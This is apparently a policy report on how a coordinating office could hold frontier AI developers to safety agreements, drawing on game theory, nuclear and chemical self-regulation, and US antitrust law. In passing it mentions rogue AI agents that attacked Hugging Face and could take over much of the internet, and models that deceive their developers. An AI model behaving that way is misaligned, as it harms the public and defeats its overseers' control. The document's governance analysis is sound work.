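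Because each evaluator has negotiated its own terms, a reader can't tell whether a milder report reflects a safer company or weaker access. The office could fix this by writing minimum terms for all its members. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, would also be a good starting point.

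The minimum terms should let evaluators send the office an unredacted report. Only the office's staff should read it, because the developers' representatives on its board work for competitors. Members would probably accept this more readily than full publication, and the executive could judge whether a company had redacted something because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing.

### Government testing

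Government testers can sometimes look for dangers that a private evaluator can't legally or safely investigate. In 2025 OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to the US and British AI institutes. According to the Future of Life Institute, both tested the model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and the British institute also tested chemistry. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements behind this work as voluntary. The same year, American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

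A private office will have trouble getting such test results because the most sensitive American tests are now classified. Even the rules can be secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that a White House meeting in August was meant to end developers' confusion about regulation, but smaller companies were unhappy that the government kept the rules private.

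The office could ask for much less than the full results. Each member could authorise the testing institute to confirm which model it received, on what date, and whether any serious finding remained unresolved. The office could then tell whether a member had skipped the tests or was about to release a model with a known problem, without learning how to build a weapon or which systems were vulnerable. If classification prevented even this confirmation, the office would at least know that it couldn't count the government's tests as evidence of safety.

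Tests before a release also come too late for some dangers, because a developer may use a model internally for months before submitting it. The office could require members to offer a model for government testing before they let it work unsupervised inside the company, whether or not they plan to sell it.

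## How developers are held to what they agreed

Once the office learns that a member has broken an agreement, the member has to face a consequence it would rather have avoided. If a developer expects to need the others' cooperation for years, the prospect of losing it may be enough without a court or a fine. Game theory can help work out when this is the case.

### When keeping an agreement pays

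Suppose several developers agree to hold back each new model until outsiders have tested it. In every round, which lasts three months, each developer either complies or secretly cuts the tests short. Five quantities matter to its choice:

- **c** is its payoff in a round when it complies and the others do too.
- **d** is its payoff in a round when it breaks the agreement. This is higher than c because it reaches customers first.
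- **p** is its payoff in every later round if the others catch and punish it. This is lower than c.
- **q** is the chance that they catch it before the next round.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

A developer that always complies gets c now, δc for the next round, δ²c for the one after, and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks the agreement once gets d now. After that it gets p for ever with probability q, or c for ever with probability 1 − q. In total, breaking the agreement is worth:

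d + δ[qp + (1 − q)c]/(1 − δ)

Complying pays if c/(1 − δ) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

δq(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)

The left side is the future loss the developer risks, and the right side is what it gains now. A developer that cheats and goes unpunished faces the same choice in the next round, so if cheating once isn't worthwhile, cheating repeatedly isn't either.

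Let c be 10, d be 16 and p be 4. A developer that cheats then gains 6 once, and punishment lowers its payoff by 6 in every later round. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance of detection (q) | Lowest δ at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Slow detection has a similar effect to unreliable detection. If the others are certain to catch a cheat but take three rounds to do it, the cheat collects 16 in each of those rounds, and δ has to be at least 0.79.

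Ordinary impatience isn't much of a problem. A company that wants a 10% yearly return has a δ of about 0.98 per quarter, which is high enough for it to comply even when it has only a 10% chance of being caught. But δ also depends on whether the developer thinks its rivals will still be able to punish it. If it believes there is a 30% chance each quarter that its models will start improving themselves so fast that no rival can ever catch up, its δ falls to about 0.68, and it will comply only if the chance of detection is almost a half. If it puts the chance of such a lead at 50%, δ drops below 0.5 and it will cheat even if detection is certain. Cheating might also make the lead more likely, which raises d. A company about to run out of money also has a low δ, because it doesn't expect to be around for the punishment.

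The leading developers are currently close together. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That should keep δ fairly high. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If developers come to believe that this acceleration will leave one of them far ahead, an agreement that worked for years could collapse within three months.

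A deposit helps most when δ is low, because a developer caught cheating loses it immediately. With δ at 0.4 and certain detection, future punishment counts as a loss of 4 for a developer that could gain 6 by cheating, so a deposit of 2 makes up the difference. With a 25% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be 20.

The other members also have to be willing to carry out the punishment. If one of six developers skips its tests and the other five respond by abandoning theirs, everyone is less safe, so the five will be tempted to forgive the offender instead. A better punishment falls mainly on the offender and does little harm to the others.

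### How the nuclear operators' institute works

American nuclear utilities built such a system after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the kind of body that a panel set up by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). They acted out of self-interest, because another serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close every plant. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill later wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the same idea.

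INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. Its influence comes from a sequence of steps:

1. **Evaluation.** A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits each plant and watches its employees work. By the time of the oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.
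2. **Grading.** The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and returns sooner to plants that do badly.
3. **Ranking.** At a closed yearly meeting, INPO's president shows the assembled chief executives how their plants compare. Those with the worst plants have to sit through this in front of people they have known for years.
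4. **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer requires them to let it see INPO's reports, and a bad grade can raise a utility's premium.
5. **Regulation.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or shut its plant, and INPO can tell the NRC about a utility that won't improve.

The public doesn't see the reports or the grades. This makes utilities more candid with INPO, but it also keeps customers and local residents from adding to the pressure.

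### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

Rees uses the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, to examine what INPO could do about a member that wouldn't listen. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive |
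| December 1985 | INPO found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate met the company's two top executives privately after an error with the control rods |
| October 1986 | INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC shut the plant after reports that operators were sleeping on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO found many of the same problems and gave the plant a 5 again |

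In the company's own interviews after the shutdown, witnesses described worse conduct. They said operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone there was asleep.

INPO was right about the plant's management more than two years before the shutdown, but it didn't catch the sleeping operators. They were caught by six General Electric engineers whom the company that ran the plant had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's management, got nowhere, and went to the NRC. Some of the misconduct may have started after INPO's October visit, but a team that makes one announced visit a year will have trouble seeing what happens on a night shift.

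INPO also had to argue for access to the evidence. On 4 December 1987 the company refused to let it read the interviews. Three days later Pate telephoned and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts, and the company let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters. The manager found a seven-inch stack of documents with no written analysis.

In his letter, Pate blamed the executives. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant's manager from their jobs, but nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced consequences. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC with a note in which he accepted full responsibility and wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Within weeks he had resigned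 and the chief executive had announced his retirement. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that August and let the plant restart in 1989.

In the model's terms, INPO had a high q and a weak p. It detected the poor management early, but low grades led to little more than some unpleasant meetings for the company. The insurer had been receiving INPO's reports since 1984, and that wasn't enough either. Peer pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. Rees also thinks INPO's authority depends heavily on the regulator behind it.

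A coordinating office could avoid some of INPO's difficulties through its contract with members. Members could promise in advance to hand over internal investigations, so the executive wouldn't have to plead for them by telephone. They could also agree on when the office escalates a warning. Pate's chronology mentions no briefing of the company's directors until August 1987, 32 months after the first warning to its chief executive. An office might give a chief executive 60 days to answer a serious finding, then write to the board, and after another 60 days write to the insurer and the regulator.

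### Why this is harder among competitors

In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies whose rates were set by the states. A utility in Pennsylvania could teach one in Georgia how to train operators without losing customers, and it gained some protection against an accident there. No utility could take over the whole electricity market, and reactors run for decades, so δ, the weight utilities gave to future payoffs relative to present ones, was close to 1.

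AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. If OpenAI's chief executive sees at a closed meeting that Anthropic got the worst grade for securing its models, he may think first of the customers he could win. A developer will therefore hide more from an office whose rankings go to its competitors than a utility hid from INPO. The office could show the other chief executives only a single overall grade, but then a chief executive whose company did badly would have less to be embarrassed about.

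Developers do share some of the utilities' fear. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to regulation of them all. But a smaller incident may send the responsible company's customers to its rivals, which then have less reason to help it improve.

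The lack of a regulator is a bigger problem, at least in the United States. INPO could rely on an agency that could shut a plant within a day. No American agency has clear statutory authority to do that to an AI model. According to Claims Journal, Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, said that an INPO for oil companies would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

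The chemical industry tried self-regulation without much of INPO's pressure. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to neighbours. Members assessed their own progress. At first no outsider checked their work, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

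*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. King and Lenox followed about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to report their toxic releases to the government, and King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release and measured how far each plant was above or below that. This let them compare members with non-members even though members tended to be larger.

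Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, already polluted more than comparable companies. They then improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for their reputation and then do little.

Companies chose whether to belong, so the comparison can't rule out that members would have done even worse outside the programme. The programme may also have helped prevent accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that membership reduced them by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have followed the codes that were in their own interest and neglected the rest, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while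 steady pollution mostly hurts other people.

If AI developers behave in the same way, a voluntary code would work best against risks that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model's weights. It would work least well when a developer gains from moving fast and the public bears the danger, which is when developers most need a coordinating body.

### Promises that AI developers have changed

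So far AI developers have made most of their safety promises to the public rather than to each other, and several have weakened or missed them.

| Developer | Promise | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | In 2023, to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI | Dissolved the team in 2024; *Fortune* reported that it never got close to that share |
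| Google | In 2023, to publish safety information with every significant new model | Published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in 2025, having called the first version experimental |
| xAI | In February 2025, to finish its draft safety framework within three months | Took about six months |

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard stopped them.

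Anthropic's change matters most, because the pause pledge was the central promise of its safety policy. Under the version in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first announce this publicly and check that the change didn't add much to the overall risk.

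These clauses are defensible. In the model, a developer gets c because the others comply too, and a company that stops alone may get much less. Agreements in repeated games also hold because each party complies only if the others do. But someone has to establish whether the others complied. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Each has a commercial reason to reach the judgment that lets it proceed, and once one relaxes its commitments, the other can cite that as a reason to do the same.

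Members of a coordinating body could keep their escape clauses but agree that only its office can declare that the conditions for using one have been met. They could also agree not to weaken a promise without giving 90 days' notice and their reasons. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they change their frameworks, but only after the change.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

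Amodei's September essay set out three steps for slowing AI down: embedded evaluators in every company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could learn much from such weak models. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

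Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators check what it does. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this doesn't slow the company down, and that the steps that would slow it down all depended on somebody else.

On 30 November Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company was voluntarily taking several first steps. It had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, says that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens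 of engineers from improving capabilities to security, safeguards and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

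A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a large part of its lead as a result. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is little evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes.

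The same post raises a more serious objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. There is some indirect evidence that the delay is real. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits. This also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay presented it as a step towards new legislation.

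Nobody has a right to object if Anthropic starts early, so the delay isn't accountability in Bovens's sense. An office could make the next delay easier to check with very little work. Members would register when they planned to start each large training run and the conditions for starting it, and the office would later check whether they had kept to those plans and conditions. The 14-day rule is harder to verify, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The office would need the company's records of what its staff used the model for, and a common definition of safety work.

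### Can a race to the top replace sanctions?

Amodei thinks one company can change the others without punishing anyone, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

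In the model, this raises c. A developer that complies gets better staff and more customers, so it has less to gain by breaking the agreement. This probably works well for practices that recruits can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It probably works less well for a long delay, because some of the best researchers want to work wherever the most capable models are. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the speed as well as the safety practices. If he is right that Anthropic's own standards are far too low, the practices don't make up for the added speed.

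OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would raise the limit in stages as their safety methods improved. OpenAI would track progress partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Two companies could therefore both claim to be under the limit, and neither could prove the other wrong. The proposal also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to make a proposal, but OpenAI didn't match Anthropic's delay.

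### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary action to be enough. In the second essay he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In September he had argued that regulation works best because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He wants federal legislation to have at least five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents publicly.
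- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and the regulator could block a dangerous one.
- **Embedded evaluators.** These would become compulsory.
- **Speed limits on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones, and the regulator could extend this.
- **Pacing.** The law would block training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let the regulator set the levels.

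The waiting periods fit the repeated game. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait by itself but would accept 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to wait too. A law can also work where the threat of future punishment fails. If the regulator checks a model before the developer can use or sell it, the developer gains nothing by cutting its tests short, so d is no higher than c and complying is in its interest at any δ. Such a check would restrain even a developer that expects a decisive lead, provided the regulator learns about the model in time.

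Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first two elements would have much force. He can't see how to write a reporting requirement that would stop xAI, Meta or even Anthropic from complying on paper while ignoring its purpose. Anthropic already keeps two documents, one to comply with California's law and another to set out its own policy. ARI would address this by having government set the standards and, at first, verify compliance itself, because there is no independent market for checking developers yet. Approved private firms would gradually take over, with the government keeping the power to step in.

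The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same "cartel" accusation as Cohere's chief executive, on the grounds that expensive rules would favour large companies over newcomers. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the state laws would exempt most newcomers, but also a small company with a dangerous model. Two of Amodei's other positions suit Anthropic less than the cartel theory would predict. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

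An American law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts them 6 to 12 months behind, so a single 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead unless they slowed down too. He thinks the United States has room for reasonable precautions, partly because it can use export controls to hold China back, but he opposes a full pause. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic dropped the same kind of promise in February, and it alone would again decide when the promise applied.

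## What antitrust law allows competing developers to agree

Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next model, which American antitrust law allows. If it had first got OpenAI to promise the same delay, both companies might have broken the law. Antitrust law is based on the idea that customers do best when rivals decide separately what to make and when to sell it, so courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals even when the purpose is good.

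### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases. But some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se". A plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider the reasons for it. Customers who win can collect three times their losses.

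Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally per se illegal. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, because the rivals promise each other not to build or launch new products.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous buildings, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a court might at least apply the rule of reason if a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, adopted an ethical rule against building unsafe AI. The rule would have to correct a market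 failure and not directly affect prices or output. A limit on the speed of training would have difficulty meeting the second condition.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 101, specifically mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Such an agreement is lawful only if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies have to judge this themselves, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they get it wrong.

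A case against German carmakers illustrates what technical cooperation between competitors the Commission permits. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes, which reassured each company that no rival would clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, although nobody had fixed prices or divided up customers. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid nothing. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the tank's filler neck, discussing the fluid's quality or jointly developing software to dose it.

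An AI pause is meant to make products safer, so developers would have a better argument than the carmakers. They would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research, including joint testing and the exchange of research results, under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of forming the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover its actual losses rather than three times as much. But the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, such as a limit on training.

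Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not qualify, because its three founders come from one part of the industry. Even if it did, the protection would not cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because it applies to the organisation and not to the companies that take part in it.

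Under guidelines in force until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC generally did not challenge collaborations between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore that threshold and add a 25% threshold for joint research, modelled on the EU's. The leading developers' combined market share probably exceeds both thresholds.

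### Three agreements in order of risk

The safest agreement is on a common format for incident reports, which lets developers compare failures while each still decides what to build and when to release it. The reports themselves can create risk if they give competitors valuable commercial information, such as that a flaw will delay a launch by two months. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this doesn't necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on capabilities or release dates.

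The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. But it doesn't permit companies to share information about "future competitive planning", and it doesn't clearly cover information about a model that deceives its own developer. Congress wrote the Act to expire in 2025 and has since extended it for short periods, so members would need to check that it is still in force.

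Agreeing on a common safety test is a little riskier but probably lawful. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing legal under the rule of reason, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason.

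The main danger is that a member uses the test against a rival. In the 1970s, an employee of a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on an engineering society's standards committee. He helped write an inquiry to the society and the society's reply. His company's salesmen then used the reply to persuade customers that a newcomer's device was unsafe. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. A coordinating office could also be held liable for what a member's engineer does in its name.

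An agreement among developers to limit the pace of training carries by far the most antitrust risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers would get weaker models, and get them later, than they would under competition. A safety test would create the same problem if members also promised each other not to release a model that failed it.

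### Four versions of coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a promise in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
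5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. The assessments of legal risk below follow Felstead.

| What makes a developer pause | Legal risk in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Low | Each developer decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| A promise to the other developers | High | Competitors commit to limiting what they supply |
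| A contract with an auditor who tests everyone's models | Lower, but still substantial | One company's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| A law | Low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Courts treat companies' separate contracts with a coordinator as an agreement among the companies if each signs because it knows the others will. This could apply to the auditor version, which is tempting for a coordinating office because each developer could sign its own contract with the office and promise its rivals nothing. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs, and it passed on each maker's assurances to the others. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed among themselves.

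Felstead also notes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but are evidence of an agreement and its terms. For example, a deposit that a developer forfeits if it releases a model early would strengthen its incentive to wait, but would also give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

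According to Legal 500, the complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and public messages from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day as acceptance. It also cites *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, as evidence that coordination had started earlier. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

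The plaintiffs' claim looks weak on the public evidence. They have to prove an agreement, and similar behaviour or a shared opinion isn't enough. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which contains no date, speed or promise. Altman matched a specific commitment, but it was to let in embedded evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow anyone down.

Private evidence could be stronger. OpenAI has acknowledged several weeks of discussions with Anthropic and Google about coordinating on safety, and if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for records of them. The plaintiffs could also use the companies' comments about antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint quotes Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A lawyer could argue that one executive recognised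 the legal problem and the other decided to go ahead regardless.

The defendants have said little in public about the merits. A few days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Bloomberg understood those talks to be about safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its users' claims to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate it from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether the complaint states a valid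 claim.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government needed to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government wouldn't have to take part in them. A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover a resulting agreement, which is what would slow developers down.

How much protection a waiver gives also depends on who issues it. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and state in a letter whether it intends to sue, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Such a letter wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit. Only Congress could give full protection under American law, and even then the European Commission could apply Article 101.

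Current and former American antitrust officials mostly think developers don't need an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security and that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products.

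Kanter is probably right about tests and incident reports. But he assumes that each company can act safely even if its competitors don't, and developers that want to agree on a pace of development dispute this. If they are right, existing law blocks the agreement they need most.

Congress has considered a narrower measure, which Gold (2026) reported on in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This would make the office's incident pool legally safer but would not authorise a limit on training.

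### Could the Accord's meetings serve as a waiver?

The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly, but government involvement does not make whatever they agree at those meetings legal. Legal 500 points out that the Accord brings together the very companies being sued and gives them no immunity.

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials knew about the purchases. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials gave no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies hadn't followed it.

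Under the modern procedure in the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested using, the government calls and chairs the meetings at which companies develop an agreement. Representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and a full transcript is kept. The attorney general then has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that stay within the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. The Accord's meetings could lead to such an agreement, but only if the government formally put them through the procedure. Otherwise, a discussion of training schedules at one of them would give plaintiffs evidence of when the companies discussed the subject and who was present.

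### Dentists, teeth whiteners and supervision

Even official status may not protect a body that competitors control from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The FTC accused the board of unfairly suppressing competition. The board replied that it was immune as a state agency.

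In *North Carolina Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the state's dental board. It held that when competitors in a market control the body that regulates it, the body is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't be a competitor in the same market. It must review the substance of the body's decisions, not just have the authority to do so, and must have the power to veto or change them.

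The ruling concerns state agencies, but federal supervision matters for similar reasons. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a broker sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off his telephone links to its members without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court gave the exchange immunity for fixing commission rates, which the SEC did review. If Congress creates a FINRA for AI, having an agency approve its important decisions would help with both antitrust law and the nondelegation doctrine. SAFA has no such supervisor, and an official who only hears about its plans at a meeting wouldn't qualify as one.

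### How an office can reduce the risk

A private office has to be designed to stay within these limits. An independent executive, rather than the members' representatives, should read confidential reports and decide which company to investigate. This makes it harder for a member to use a safety finding against a rival, as happened with the boiler devices. The Sherman Act still applies to the office, because competitors who agree to obey an independent person have made an agreement with each other. If the contract required every member to stop training whenever the executive ordered it, a court could treat that as a joint pause.

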